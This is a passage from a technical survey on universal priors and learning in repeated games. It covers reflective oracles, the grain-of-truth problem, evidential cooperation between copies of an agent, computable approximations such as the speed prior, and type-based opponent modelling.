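0.127 · u₁ + 0.873 · u₂ = 0.127 · u₃ + 0.873 · u₄

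where u₁ and u₂ are its utilities from showing heads when the matcher shows heads or tails, and u₃ and u₄ are its utilities from showing tails. If nature drew these utilities from a continuous range, the chance that they satisfy the equation exactly is zero. There are only countably many finite histories, and so only countably many forecasts that the player could ever make. The chance that any of them produces a tie is therefore also zero.

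This argument assumes that players care only about the current round. A patient player might accept a loss now to influence later play, so Foster and Young need a longer proof for the general case. They show that if both players predicted well, both would have to randomise in each of the next m rounds, for arbitrarily large m. Each would have to be indifferent between showing heads m times and showing tails m times. For large m, holding the other payoffs fixed, at most one value of a payoff parameter makes these plans equally good, and a parameter drawn from a continuous distribution has probability zero of taking that value.

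The theorem starts from a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium gives every action positive probability. A single random draw before the first round changes each payoff slightly, so the game actually played is only close to zero-sum. Both players know the distribution of the draws, but each learns only its own payoffs. The players are perfectly rational, may have any discount factors below 1, and learn only from observed actions. For almost every draw, it is certain that some player never learns to predict, meaning that its average squared error doesn't tend to zero. Play also fails to come close to a Nash equilibrium.

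If each player in matching pennies plays a best response to the other's past frequencies, the long-run frequencies of heads and tails approach those of the equilibrium. But the players never use the equilibrium policies, because in almost every round each of them chooses one side with certainty. An outsider might not notice the difference.

### An oracle that randomises

The reflective oracle, which Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, offered a way round these results. Each query to the oracle is whether a program T, given an input x, outputs 1 with a probability greater than a fraction p. T can toss coins and consult the same oracle.

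Leike and colleagues define the oracle by two rules:

- If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the answer is always yes.
- If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the answer is always no.

In every other case the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random. One can picture it as an infinite table that lists the probability of a yes for each query. The table must be self-consistent, because its entries affect what the programs do, which in turn determines which entries the rules allow.

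The obvious threat is a program that queries the oracle for a forecast of its own output and then does the opposite. Let T query whether T outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle returns yes with probability a, T outputs 1 with probability 1 − a.

| Probability a of a yes | What T does | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
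| Below 1/2 | Outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 | Always yes, so a = 1: contradiction |
| Above 1/2 | Outputs 0 with probability above 1/2 | Always no, so a = 0: contradiction |
| Exactly 1/2 | Outputs each with probability 1/2 | Anything, so a = 1/2 is allowed |

The oracle would contradict itself if it had to give a fixed answer, but it can avoid this by tossing a fair coin. T's output probability then equals the threshold exactly, where the rules allow either answer. This also works at other thresholds. If T asks about 0.3 instead, the oracle says yes with probability 0.7, and T outputs 1 with probability 0.3.

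This handles one awkward program, but the table has to satisfy the rules for all of them at once. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a table exists, much as a similar theorem guarantees that games have equilibria in which players randomise.

A program can use the oracle to find another program's output probability by repeatedly halving the range. If the oracle returns yes at 1/2, the program next queries 3/4, and so on. Ten queries narrow the probability to a range of about 0.001. A random answer can occur only if the queried value exactly equals the probability, and the search still converges to it.

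Suppose that a program T outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise runs for ever. The oracle must answer yes below 0.5 and no above 0.7, but either answer is allowed in between. In the stricter definition that Wyeth and colleagues use, the oracle switches from yes to no at a single cut-off in that gap, say 0.6. Its answers then match those for a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. The oracle thus divides the missing probability between the two outputs, which turns every semimeasure into a proper measure.

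### Approximating the oracle

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that at least one is limit-computable. Their procedure builds a table of answers one query at a time. At stage k, the table covers the first k queries, and its entries are multiples of 2^(−k). The procedure checks the rules by running the programs in those queries for k steps, which takes a finite time. If it can't extend the table without breaking a rule, it goes back and tries another entry.

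Each stage has finitely many possible tables, so the procedure can return to any given stage only finitely often. The early entries eventually settle, although nobody can tell when they have. A reflective oracle is therefore weaker than a halting oracle. If programs could use every reflective oracle to decide halting, one of them could calculate this limit-computable oracle's answer about it, instead of asking, and do the opposite without any randomness, so no consistent answer would exist.

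### A class that contains its own best replies

Every program that can consult a given reflective oracle specifies a policy, with the oracle completing any missing probability. A program can therefore list all these policies without checking which programs always produce an output. The list includes every computable policy, since a program need not consult the oracle.

Wyeth and colleagues next show that the class contains a mixture that dominates all its members. Such a mixture's prediction of the next move depends on how well each policy predicted the earlier moves and on the mixture's own predictions of them. They write a program that gets its own earlier predictions by querying the oracle about itself on shorter histories, so the definition isn't circular. The program belongs to the class and, for each policy in the class, gives every sequence of moves at least a fixed fraction of the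 probability that the policy gives it.

A diagonal argument made this impossible for ordinary computable policies. Here the agent that always makes the less likely move still has a program, which queries the oracle on whether the mixture gives heads a probability above 1/2 and shows tails if it does. Suppose the agent's weight in the mixture is 2^(−30). Each round in which the mixture favours one move and the agent makes the other adds more than one bit to the mixture's log loss, so the expected number of such rounds is at most 30. In every other round, the mixture gives heads a probability of exactly 1/2, and the agent's move depends on the oracle's random answer.

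The class must also contain best replies. With the oracle's help, a program can estimate to any desired precision how much each action is worth to a player with given beliefs. Estimates alone don't reveal whether two actions are worth exactly the same, so a program that waited until it knew which was better might wait for ever. Leike and colleagues get round this with one more query. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they construct a program that outputs 1 with probability

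½ · (value of heads − value of tails + 1)

and ask the oracle whether this exceeds 1/2. If heads is worth 0.6 and tails 0.5, the probability is 0.55, the oracle says yes and the player shows heads. If the values are equal, the oracle may say anything, but then either side is a best reply.

A best reply to the mixture is therefore in the class. The oracle also makes players randomise in matching pennies, even though they have no preference for doing so. When heads and tails have the same expected payoff, the player's move follows the oracle's random answer, whose probability must be consistent with the oracle's other answers.

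### The convergence theorems

Leike and colleagues first consider players who know the game and each other's policies. For any game that a program with the oracle can represent, they show that the class contains policies that are each optimal given the others, even after histories that never occur. The proofs of the multi-player results are in Leike's thesis.

The 2016 paper says that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies immediately to players who know the game but have to learn each other's policies. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, object that the paper neither constructed the required class of policies nor proved that the class met the theorem's conditions. The 2016 paper also claimed that all players must know the others are Bayesian, which is unnecessary. The later paper supplies the class, the mixture and the proof. It also extends the oracle from two possible outputs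 to any finite number, and lets different players have different actions.

With probability 1, Bayesian players who use this mixture in a known, computable repeated game will eventually play much as they would in an ε-Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, if they care little about the future, each ends up showing heads about half the time, in a way the other cannot exploit.

Players who don't know the game may fail even with a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues describe two players who don't know they are playing matching pennies. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the mismatcher always shows heads, so the matcher wins two-thirds of the rounds and the mismatcher one-third. Either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern, but suitable dogmatic priors, of the kind described in the previous section, make each expect disaster if it deviates.

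Thompson sampling prevents this. Each player samples from a class of environments that covers both the rules of the game and the other players, so it doesn't need to know at the start that other players exist. Then, for every ε, the probability that a given player is within ε of its best reply tends to 1.

| What players don't know | How they choose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Best reply | Exact equilibrium |
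| The other policies, in a repeated game | Best reply to the mixture | Eventually close to an ε-Nash equilibrium |
| The game and the other policies | Best reply to a mixture | May never approach equilibrium |
| The game and the other policies | Thompson sampling | Probability of being within ε of a best reply tends to 1 |

With a limit-computable oracle, the policies in these theorems are limit-computable too. Thompson sampling needs one adjustment for universal priors because the usual weights 2^(−K) add up to less than one, so a random draw may pick no hypothesis and leave the player stuck. Wyeth and colleagues therefore require weights that add up to exactly one and that a program can calculate to any given precision.

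### Why the impossibility results don't apply

Wyeth and colleagues restate Nachbar's results from 1997 and 2005 as four conditions that cannot all hold for any class of policies in games such as matching pennies. The conditions are that players learn to predict each other, the class is closed under simple changes such as renaming actions, every player always has an approximately best reply in the class, and every randomising policy has a deterministic counterpart in the class. The oracle's class meets all of these except the last.

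The proof uses a policy that, in round t, asks the oracle about program t on the list and makes the opposite of the move the oracle names. If program t is deterministic, the policy is certain to differ from it in that round. Every deterministic policy in the class is on the list, so each one at some point makes a move that this policy has no chance of making.

Nachbar defends the condition by arguing that randomising makes a policy more complicated. One can make a randomising policy deterministic by ranking the actions and always taking the highest-ranked one that has positive probability. His argument seems right for ordinary programs that list their probabilities explicitly. But a program with a reflective oracle can't reliably tell whether an action's probability is exactly zero, because the oracle may answer arbitrarily at the threshold. The deterministic version can therefore be harder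 to compute than the random one.

The answer to Foster and Young relies on a different assumption, because the new theorems cover only games that a program can represent. Foster and Young's payoffs come from a continuous range, so with probability 1 no program can compute them. There are only countably many computable payoff tables and histories, so an exact tie between two actions no longer has to have probability zero. Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle's treatment of programs that don't halt gives it enough influence over the mixture to make two actions exactly equal in value.

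This reply is consistent, but it depends on details too fine for anyone to measure, such as whether a player's liking for ice cream is a computable number. If Foster and Young's small random changes describe real payoffs fairly well, their conclusion stands, and the oracle's class doesn't help.

### Whose oracle?

All the players must consult the same oracle. Two observers with different oracles may each be missing from the other's list, just like two observers with ordinary universal priors. Wyeth and colleagues say the assumption of a shared oracle is hard to justify for people in general. They suggest, more speculatively, that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

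The choice of oracle also matters more than the choice of reference machine, because changing the oracle can change which hypotheses are in the class, while changing the machine changes only their weights. An oracle can complete a program that never outputs anything in any way, so for any probability measure, some reflective oracle makes that measure computable. Every such class contains the computable measures, and Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether the classes have anything else in common. A shared oracle also settles all the ties consistently, which provides much of the coordination that game theorists hoped learning would explain.

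The theorems also do not establish how long convergence takes. The earlier log-loss bound still limits a player's total excess loss, but not when the losses occur. A player who has to approximate the oracle faces a further delay of unknown length.

The assumption of a shared oracle is easiest to accept when there is only one reasoner. An agent that predicts its own future moves can use the same oracle for itself and its surroundings.

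## Whether your own choice is evidence about the other agent

If an observer uses one prior to predict both its own moves and the agent's, the two may be correlated under that prior. The observer's decision to cooperate is evidence about what the agent will do if the agent could be running the same program. Earlier sections ruled out this correlation by separating the observer from the agent.

### Moves as evidence and moves as interventions

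Suppose the observer thinks it lives in one of two equally likely universes, each a program that generates everybody's moves, including the observer's. The observer and the agent each cooperate with probability 0.9 in the friendly universe and 0.1 in the hostile one. Within either universe, they choose independently.

The observer now cooperates. If it treats its own move like any other data, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the friendly universe from 50 to 90 per cent, and the observer expects the agent to cooperate with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it treats the move as an intervention, something imposed on the universe from outside, the probability of the friendly universe stays at 50 per cent, and so does the probability that the agent will cooperate.

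Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, makes the second treatment a rule of universal induction. His hypotheses are programs that generate complete histories, with the observer's moves a₁, a₂, … and the observations o₁, o₂, … that follow them. The weight of hypothesis p is then proportional to

w(p) × P_p(o₁ | a₁) × P_p(o₂ | a₁ o₁ a₂) × …

The weight on p excludes the probabilities that p gave to the observer's own moves, so a new move leaves all the weights unchanged until the next observation. Ortega wants to prevent what he calls learning from one's own actions. Without this rule, an observer that cooperated on a whim would become confident that the agents around it cooperate.

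The omitted probabilities still have a use, because Ortega's agent doesn't maximise reward. It draws a hypothesis at random according to the current weights and makes the move that hypothesis predicts for it. It therefore learns to act by continuing patterns it has seen in others. Its expected number of mistakes is finite if the right continuation follows a deterministic computable rule and the agent sometimes sees that continuation and sometimes has to produce it.

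### Decoupled and coupled priors

One can also keep the observer's moves from counting as evidence about the agent by choosing a suitable prior. If a universe gives every possible move and observation a positive probability after every history, it splits uniquely into a policy π for the observer and an environment ν, which contains the agent. Meulemans and colleagues call a prior decoupled if

w(π, ν) = w(π) · w(ν) for every pair,

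and coupled otherwise. With a decoupled prior, the observer's moves tell it only about its own policy. Meulemans and colleagues prove that an observer with such a prior that plans optimally behaves exactly like one that never modelled itself. The solution to the grain of truth problem by Wyeth and colleagues belongs to this case, since each player assumes that the others' policies are independent draws.

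The degree of coupling in a particular universe is

S = log₂ [ w(π, ν) / (w(π) · w(ν)) ]

In the example, the friendly universe, its policy and its environment each have weight 1/2. The product of the policy and environment weights is 1/4, half the universe's weight, so S is 1 bit. The average of S over the prior is the mutual information between policy and environment, which measures how much learning one reveals about the other.

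A prior based on program length produces coupling automatically. Suppose the observer's program is 500 bits long. Describing a universe that runs this program twice takes about 500 bits plus a short instruction to run it again, say 5 bits. Describing a universe that runs it alongside an unrelated program of the same length takes about 1,000 bits, or about 700 if the two programs share 300 bits of code. The probability that the agent runs the observer's program is therefore roughly 2^(−5) under the coupled prior, compared with roughly 2^(−500) under a decoupled one. Meulemans and colleagues argue that such similarities are common in practice, because agents may have a shared origin, such as genes or the same base model, or may independently find the same solution to a problem.

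Their general result is that the Solomonoff prior over universes is always coupled. The mutual information between policy and environment is positive, and S is arbitrarily large for some universes. The definition of S above assumes that every universe on the list gives every history positive probability, and they treat the general case separately. The result depends on using the description length of the universe as a whole. For computable policies and environments, the weights 2^(−K(π)−K(ν)), which use separate description lengths for the policy and the environment, also give every pair positive probability, but these weights are decoupled.

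Coupling can improve predictions. By the earlier bound on log loss, an observer that predicts both its own moves and its surroundings loses at most about 505 bits in the universe with two copies, instead of about 1,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the coupled mixture predicts at least as well as its decoupled counterpart on average, but this average is over universes drawn from the coupled prior itself. They also note that the two mixtures can give identical predictions even when the prior is strongly coupled, so positive mutual information doesn't guarantee a difference in what the observer expects.

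### Causal and evidential choice

Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it would cause, while evidential decision theory evaluates it by how good the news would be if one learned one had taken it. The two disagree about the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a player plays a single round against an exact copy of itself.

The players move at the same time, so neither move can cause the other. A causal reasoner therefore uses the same probability s that the other agent cooperates, whichever move it considers. Cooperating is worth 3s and defecting is worth 5s + (1 − s) = 1 + 4s, so defecting is always better. For an evidential reasoner, the probability that the other agent cooperates is a if the reasoner cooperates and b if it defects, so it compares 3a with 1 + 4b.

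| What the observer believes | Method | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The universe is friendly or hostile | Causal | 1.5 | 3 |
| The universe is friendly or hostile | Evidential | 2.46 | 1.72 |
| The agent is an exact copy, as likely to cooperate as to defect | Causal | 1.5 | 3 |
| The agent is an exact copy, as likely to cooperate as to defect | Evidential | 3 | 1 |

Meulemans and colleagues build their agents on the evidential method. An embedded best response is a policy that maximises expected reward when the agent conditions on its own moves as well as on what it observes. The causal alternative they describe updates the weights of universes on observations only, as Ortega does. Conditioning on a move requires the mixture to give that move a positive probability, a condition they call a grain of uncertainty. Adding one universe in which everything happens at random satisfies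 this condition.

They give two reasons for using the evidential method: it opens up new ways to cooperate, and current AI models also estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent interventions. Neither reason shows that the method is right, though they also cite philosophers who defend it on other grounds.

### Copies that have to find out

Real copies may not know that they are copies. Meulemans and colleagues work through a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between two observers with the same program and prior. Each observer cares only about the current round. It gives probability α to the hypothesis that the other agent runs the same policy as it does, and 1 − α to the hypothesis that the other agent's policy was drawn independently from a list of deterministic policies. The payoffs here are 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

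Let m be the probability that a policy drawn from the list would have made all the moves seen so far. If the agent is a copy, one draw has to fit the record, and if it is independent, two draws do. The likelihoods are therefore m and m², and

P(copy | history) = α / (α + (1 − α) · m)

The observer's next move doesn't change the probability that the agent is a copy, because both hypotheses predict that move equally well. But it does change the forecast of the agent's move, because a copy will make the same move. With these payoffs, cooperating is better exactly when the probability of a copy exceeds 1/2.

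For example, suppose that policies which always defect against a defector have 30 per cent of the weight on the list, and that half of the remaining weight switches to cooperation in each round. The probability of a copy then develops as follows:

| Rounds of mutual defection | α = 30% | α = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 28% |
| 2 | 47% | 34% |
| 3 | 53% | 39% |
| Limit | Not reached | 45% |

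With α at 30 per cent, both observers cooperate in round 4. This raises the probability of a copy to 91 per cent, because few policies on the list would have switched in exactly that round. The observers then keep cooperating. With α at 20 per cent, they defect forever. The threshold for α is m/(1 + m), where m is the weight of the policies that always defect. Here it is 23 per cent.

Under the intervention rule, neither observer would ever learn that it faces a copy. The evidence for copying is the match between the observer's moves and the agent's, but under the rule only the agent's moves count as evidence. The copy hypothesis and the independent one predict those moves equally well, so their odds stay at α to 1 − α however long the match continues. The observer can still learn about itself from the agent. If it may share the agent's policy, the agent's moves are evidence about its own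 policy, and an observer of the kind Ortega describes would then imitate those moves.

### Embedded equilibria

In a Nash equilibrium, each player assumes that the others would keep their policies if it changed its own. Players who think their policies are linked cannot assume this, so Meulemans and colleagues define two new kinds of equilibrium.

A subjective embedded equilibrium is a set of policies and beliefs, one of each per player. Each player's policy is an embedded best response to their beliefs, and those beliefs give the correct probabilities for the play that occurs. In an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium, the beliefs may differ from the true probabilities by up to ε in total variation distance.

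In the exact version, if both players are certain to cooperate, the probability that the agent defects if the player does is conditional on an event of probability zero. The definition therefore takes this probability as a limit. Suppose a player believes that both cooperate with probability 1 − δ and that both defect with probability δ. For any δ > 0, the probability that the agent defects if the player does is 1. As δ shrinks to zero, the player becomes certain of mutual cooperation but keeps this conditional belief, so cooperation remains its best response.

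An embedded equilibrium replaces these private beliefs about deviations with a shared distribution q over the universes the players consider possible. The players also know the environment and each other's policies. A player considering a move it would never make uses q to predict what the others would do in a universe where it made that move. If the policies are independent under q, the result is a Nash equilibrium. If q assigns probability only to universes in which both players act alike, mutual cooperation in the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma is an embedded equilibrium, although it is not a Nash equilibrium.

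It isn't a correlated equilibrium either. In a correlated equilibrium, a common device sends each player a private signal, as traffic lights do for drivers. The signals can make the players' actions match, but a player who ignores its own signal still expects the others to follow theirs.

The convergence theorem covers the same kind of repeated game as Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. It assumes that each player uses an embedded best response and has a mixture with both a grain of uncertainty and a grain of truth. The grain of truth must now cover the player's own policy too. Under these assumptions, for every ε there is a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the policies and beliefs form an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium of the rest of the game. If all the players also use the same mixture, their play comes close to that of an ε-embedded equilibrium.

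The distinction matters more for embedded players than for ordinary Bayesian players. Once ordinary Bayesian players correctly predict the play in a repeated game, their play matches that of some Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues give a counterexample to the corresponding claim for embedded players. If players also have to learn the payoffs, the equilibrium concept rules out almost nothing, because any set of deterministic policies is then a subjective embedded equilibrium under suitably dogmatic beliefs.

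### The reflective universal inductor

The theorem is useful only if some broad class of universes contains the players who reason about it. An ordinary Solomonoff mixture over joint histories does not meet this condition, and neither does AIXI's mixture. Reflective oracles solve the problem here too, and Meulemans and colleagues propose the reflective universal inductor as an alternative.

The inductor is a universal mixture over programs that can query an oracle about the mixture itself. Each query tests whether the mixture assigns a probability greater than p to the next bit being b after history h. As with a reflective oracle, the answer may be random only when the probability equals p exactly, and the answers must be consistent with the programs that depend on them. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists for every lower semicomputable universal prior, but leave open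 whether a prior can have more than one.

The inductor is closer to Solomonoff's original construction than a reflective oracle is, because it leaves the probability of programs that run forever out of the mixture instead of dividing it among the outputs. But all players who use the inductor must have the same prior. For each output bit, a program must also set a maximum number of queries before making any, so it can plan only a finite number of steps ahead. Players still converge to an approximate subjective equilibrium if they look further ahead over time, without limit, and their calculations become ever more accurate.

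### How strong the link has to be

Few agents are exact copies. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 again, suppose that the observer and the agent run the same deciding routine with probability r, and that otherwise the agent cooperates with probability s whatever the observer does. The evidential reasoner should then cooperate if

r > (1 + s) / (3 + s)

This threshold is one-third if an unrelated agent would certainly defect, about 43 per cent if it is equally likely to cooperate or defect (s = 1/2), and one-half if it would certainly cooperate. Below the threshold, the link does not change the observer's choice.

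The theorem on mutual information shows only that the information between policy and environment is above zero, not that the link is ever this strong. At s = 1/2, with both of the observer's moves equally likely beforehand, the threshold corresponds to the two agents' moves matching five times in seven, or about 0.14 bits of mutual information between them.

Shared code does not imply similar behaviour either. An agent could run the observer's 500-bit program and then make the opposite move. Describing both takes only a few bits more than describing one, so S is close to 500 bits, yet their moves never match. An observer who suspected that it faced such an agent would have an even stronger reason to defect, since its defection would be evidence that the agent will cooperate. One round of play distinguishes this agent from an exact copy, but in a one-round game the observer has to rely on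 the prior weights of the two hypotheses.

Those weights depend on the reference machine. Meulemans and colleagues argue that Occam's razor favours a large α, because a universe with two identical agents has about half the description length of one with two different agents of similar complexity. This is true of any one pair of different agents, but α compares all the universes with copies to all the universes with independent agents. There are so many possible second programs that their combined weight makes up for the extra length of each, so α depends on the length of the instruction "run it again" compared with that of "now read another program". The argument shows that a complex agent's copy need not have a negligible weight, but not that α is large.

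On a machine where the copying instruction is ten bits longer, an α of 30 per cent falls to about 0.04 per cent. Ten extra bits for tit-for-tat delayed the right answer by ten rounds in the earlier example, but here the delay can be permanent. In the example with two copies, the probability of a copy would never exceed about 0.14 per cent, because two independent players who always defect would produce the same record. The observers would need a more varied shared history to make up the difference, and they don't produce one while both keep defecting.

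### Whether a correlation is a reason to act

A causal reasoner objects that the observer's choice doesn't change which universe it is in. In the friendly-or-hostile example, the agent's disposition is already fixed, and the observer earns more by defecting in either universe. The causal reasoner therefore considers it a mistake to cooperate just because cooperating is evidence that the agent is friendly.

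The usual reply is that an exact copy follows the same reasoning to the same conclusion, so "I defect and it cooperates" isn't a possible outcome. This is a strong reply for copies, but it doesn't apply to every correlation in the prior. Under the friendly-universe hypothesis, the observer cooperates nine times in ten. If the observer actually chooses by comparing expected rewards, and would do so in either universe, then its choice is not evidence about which one it is in, and the 82 per cent forecast came from a wrong model of the observer's own decision.

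A grain of truth corrects this model over time, because the observer's predictions of its own moves converge to the truth. But an observer that is certain of its next move learns nothing from making it, so the evidential link remains only in its beliefs about moves it will not make. In the cooperative equilibrium, each copy believes that if it defected, the other would defect too. If a random fault made just one of them defect, the other would still cooperate in that round, contrary to this belief, but neither copy can discover the error as long as both cooperate.

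The choice of decision theory may also matter less than the choice of hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues describe a decoupled observer that doesn't know the rules of the game and gives probability α to an environment that copies its current move. Two such observers start to cooperate under the same condition on α as the embedded ones, each believing that its own cooperation causes the other's. This belief is false but predicts every round correctly. Earlier sections excluded this hypothesis because the players move at the same time. An observer who knows that the moves are simultaneous can therefore reach mutual cooperation in a single round only by treating its own choice as evidence.

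## Computable versions and how well they predict

No program can calculate a universal prior's predictions, so an observer has to approximate them. The simplest way is to run every program up to some length for a limited number of steps and ignore any that haven't finished. This makes the predictions less precise and also removes some policies from those the observer considers.

### Neth's dilemma

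Neth argues that advocates of universal priors cannot combine two of their usual replies to objections, because computable approximations of these priors need not converge. The first reply, to the objection that the prior depends on the reference machine, is that any two universal priors converge. The second, to the objection that nobody can compute the prior, is that a program can approximate it.

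To guide decisions, an approximation must be a computable probability measure. A program must be able to calculate its probabilities in a finite time, and they must add up properly, because otherwise the observer could accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that every such measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence. The agent that always makes the move its observer considers less likely is based on his construction. Two approximations can give probability zero to different sequences, so a sequence with zero probability under one may have positive probability under the other. Absolute continuity then fails, and the merging theorem no longer applies.

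A 2018 theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart shows that the failure is worse. If one prior gives positive probability to something that the other rules out, the first must also give positive probability to polarisation, in which the same evidence drives the two priors towards a total variation distance of 1, the largest possible disagreement.

For example, suppose two observers use the same reference machine and consider every program of up to 40 bits. The first allows each program 1,000 steps per move, and the second allows a million. The agent runs a 35-bit program that takes 50,000 steps per move, and no faster program can predict its moves better than chance. The second observer soon predicts every move almost with certainty, and becomes more certain as the rounds continue. The first keeps giving each move a probability of about 1/2, however many rounds it sees, so it gives the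 agent's actual infinite sequence of future moves a probability of zero.

Here the observers differ in how they approximate a single prior. Neth points out that the same thing can happen if they use one approximation method on two different machines. The preference for one machine, which was supposed to disappear with enough data, may then last forever.

### Possible replies

One could accept only approximations that agree about what is impossible. Neth replies that all of them would rule out some computable sequence in advance, whereas the universal prior was meant to find every computable pattern. This is a serious problem for a theory of all induction, but a smaller one for an observer of agents. If two observers both list every policy that some program of up to 40 bits can carry out in a million steps per move, and the agent's policy is on the list, they will converge whatever positive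 weights they use. They may be wrong about slower or more complicated agents, but they know which agents they have left out.

Another reply is that the observer's real probabilities are the uncomputable ones, and the program is only a tool for approximating them. Neth doubts that anyone can hold uncomputable probabilities, since it seems that a physical system can only represent and act on a computable prior. He admits that this depends on what it takes for an agent to have a particular prior, which he leaves open.

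Subjectivists can answer Neth's argument most easily, because they never expected people with different assumptions to agree in the end. Neth says that the argument raises no new problem for them. Under log loss, a computable mixture still loses at most log₂(1/w) bits more than any policy on its own list, where w is that policy's weight, but this guarantee no longer covers every computable policy.

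### Charging for running time

The speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, replaces the sharp time limit with a gradual penalty. In a simple version of the idea, a program p that takes t steps to print the record x contributes

2^(−ℓ(p)) / t

to the probability of x. Doubling the running time therefore has the same effect as adding one bit to the program, and the total charge is ℓ(p) + log₂ t bits. The table gives the charge for four programs after 1,000 moves, with invented lengths and running times.

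| Program | Length in bits | Steps for 1,000 moves | Charge for time | Total charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 5 | 10 thousand | 13 bits | 18 bits |
| A learner that rereads the whole history each round | 30 | 1 million | 20 bits | 50 bits |
| A planner that searches 20 rounds ahead | 30 | 1,000 × 4²⁰ | 50 bits | 80 bits |
| A simulated universe with intelligent life | 200 | 10³⁰ | 100 bits | 300 bits |

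A prior based on length alone gives the learner and the planner equal weight, but this one makes the planner about a billion times less likely. Each extra round of search has four possible outcomes, so it multiplies the work by four and adds a two-bit penalty. This prior also heavily penalises the simulated civilisations in the malign-prior argument.

The penalty makes the prior computable. To find the probability of x to within 0.001, one can run all programs for 1,000 steps and ignore those that need longer. The ignored programs contribute less than 0.001 in total, because the penalty divides each of their weights by more than 1,000 and the undivided weights sum to at most 1 by the Kraft inequality. But this is far from practical. If the best explanation of the record has a penalized weight of 2^(−40), the required precision is finer than 2^(−40), which means running programs for more than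 a trillion steps.

An agent's running time can also prevent the observer from learning at all. Suppose an agent reviews every possible history of the game before each move, so that its running time quadruples each round. Its program then loses two bits of weight per round, even if it predicts perfectly, while the fair-coin hypothesis loses only slightly more than one. Unless some faster program produces the same moves, the observer will therefore treat the agent as a coin, however long the game lasts.

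Putnam's argument also applies to the speed prior, because that prior is computable. But an agent that calculates the prior's predictions and does the opposite has to be very slow. Using the speed prior therefore means assuming that agents don't do enormous amounts of computation between moves, which is reasonable for most agents an observer could meet.

Penalizing computation time doesn't remove the dependence on the machine. One machine may need the square of the number of steps that another needs, which doubles the time penalty. The gap between the two penalties then grows with the length of the record, so the compiler argument no longer limits it to a constant.

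### A finite list of types

Most working systems start from a short list of policies, called types, instead of a universal prior. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* analyses this method through an algorithm called Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination. The observer updates its beliefs about the listed types, builds a tree of possible futures, weights each branch by these beliefs and the types' predictions, and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the depth of the tree.

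The paper compares three ways of forming the posterior:

| Rule | How it combines the evidence | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Multiplies a type's probabilities for the observed actions | An agent with one fixed type |
| Sum | Adds those probabilities | An agent whose type is redrawn every round |
| Correlated | Multiplies across agents within a round, then adds over rounds | Several agents whose redrawn types depend on one another |

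The product rule is ordinary Bayesian updating and has the guarantee described earlier. If the true type is on the list, the observer's predictions become accurate, though the observer may never identify the type.

The sum rule works only if the types eventually stop randomising and stop choosing the same actions. The paper measures these conditions with two averages, stochasticity and overlap, which must both tend to zero. Stochasticity runs from 0 if the listed types are all deterministic to 1 if they all choose uniformly. Overlap is the average probability that the types gave to the observed action, counting only rounds in which at least two of them gave it a positive probability.

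The five types in the running example don't meet these conditions. While both players cooperate, three types give cooperation a probability of 1, the coin gives it 1/2 and always-defect gives it 0. Overlap is therefore 3.5/5, or 0.7, and stochasticity is 0.2 because one type in five randomises fully. The paper recommends lists with little overlap, since similar types waste time and memory. A universal class, by contrast, contains infinitely many programs that agree for any chosen length of time before they differ.

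The correlated rule matters when there are several other agents. Suppose there are two, and each is randomly assigned a new type every round, either one that always plays A or one that always plays B, but the two never have the same type. The sum rule considers each agent separately, so it gives each of the four combinations of types a probability of 1/4, although two of the combinations never occur. The correlated rule gives the other two 1/2 each. It succeeds under the same conditions as the sum rule but has to keep a weight for every combination. With three other agents and ten possible types for each, that means 1,000 weights instead of 30.

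### Priors that affect payoffs after the type is known

The paper also tests whether the starting weights matter in practice. Its experiments used 78 repeated games with two players and two actions each, in which both players rank the four outcomes without ties. The observer had a list of ten types, always including the true one. The types included small decision trees and neural networks bred by an evolutionary program, as well as agents that try to lead the other player into a particular pattern of play. Some opponents tried to learn the observer's behaviour over 10,000 rounds.

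The observer often identified the true type after three to five rounds, and in most cases within twenty. Even so, the prior could change the observer's average payoff for the rest of the game. The experimenters explain that different priors lead to different opening moves, the other player adapts to them, and the game settles into a different pattern. An observer that plans far enough ahead can correct a bad start. But planning moderately further ahead sometimes made the prior matter more, because the observer could now see differences between types that lay beyond its earlier planning horizon.

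In this case the observer's beliefs become correct, but only after its opening moves have shaped the other player's behaviour. This differs from the uncorrected errors described earlier, where the observer never tested its belief about grim trigger.

Some priors had consistent effects across the games. The "utility" prior weights each type by the tenth power of what the observer could earn against it in the first five rounds. In the running example, the observer could earn 25 points against always cooperate and 17 against tit-for-tat, so always cooperate would start with about 95 per cent of the weight. This prior is not based on how common the types are, yet it raised the observer's payoffs. Another prior, based on what the other player would earn, raised the other player's payoffs and the joint total. A prior may therefore help the observer choose good actions even if it is a poor estimate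 of which type the observer will meet.

### If the true type is missing

A short list of types will often omit the true one. According to *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, the observer can still complete its task optimally if a relation called probabilistic bisimulation holds. Two processes are bisimilar if their states can be paired so that paired states lead to paired states with the same probabilities. For instance, an observer that only needs ten rounds of cooperation could list grim trigger instead of tit-for-tat and lose nothing, as long as the observer never defects.

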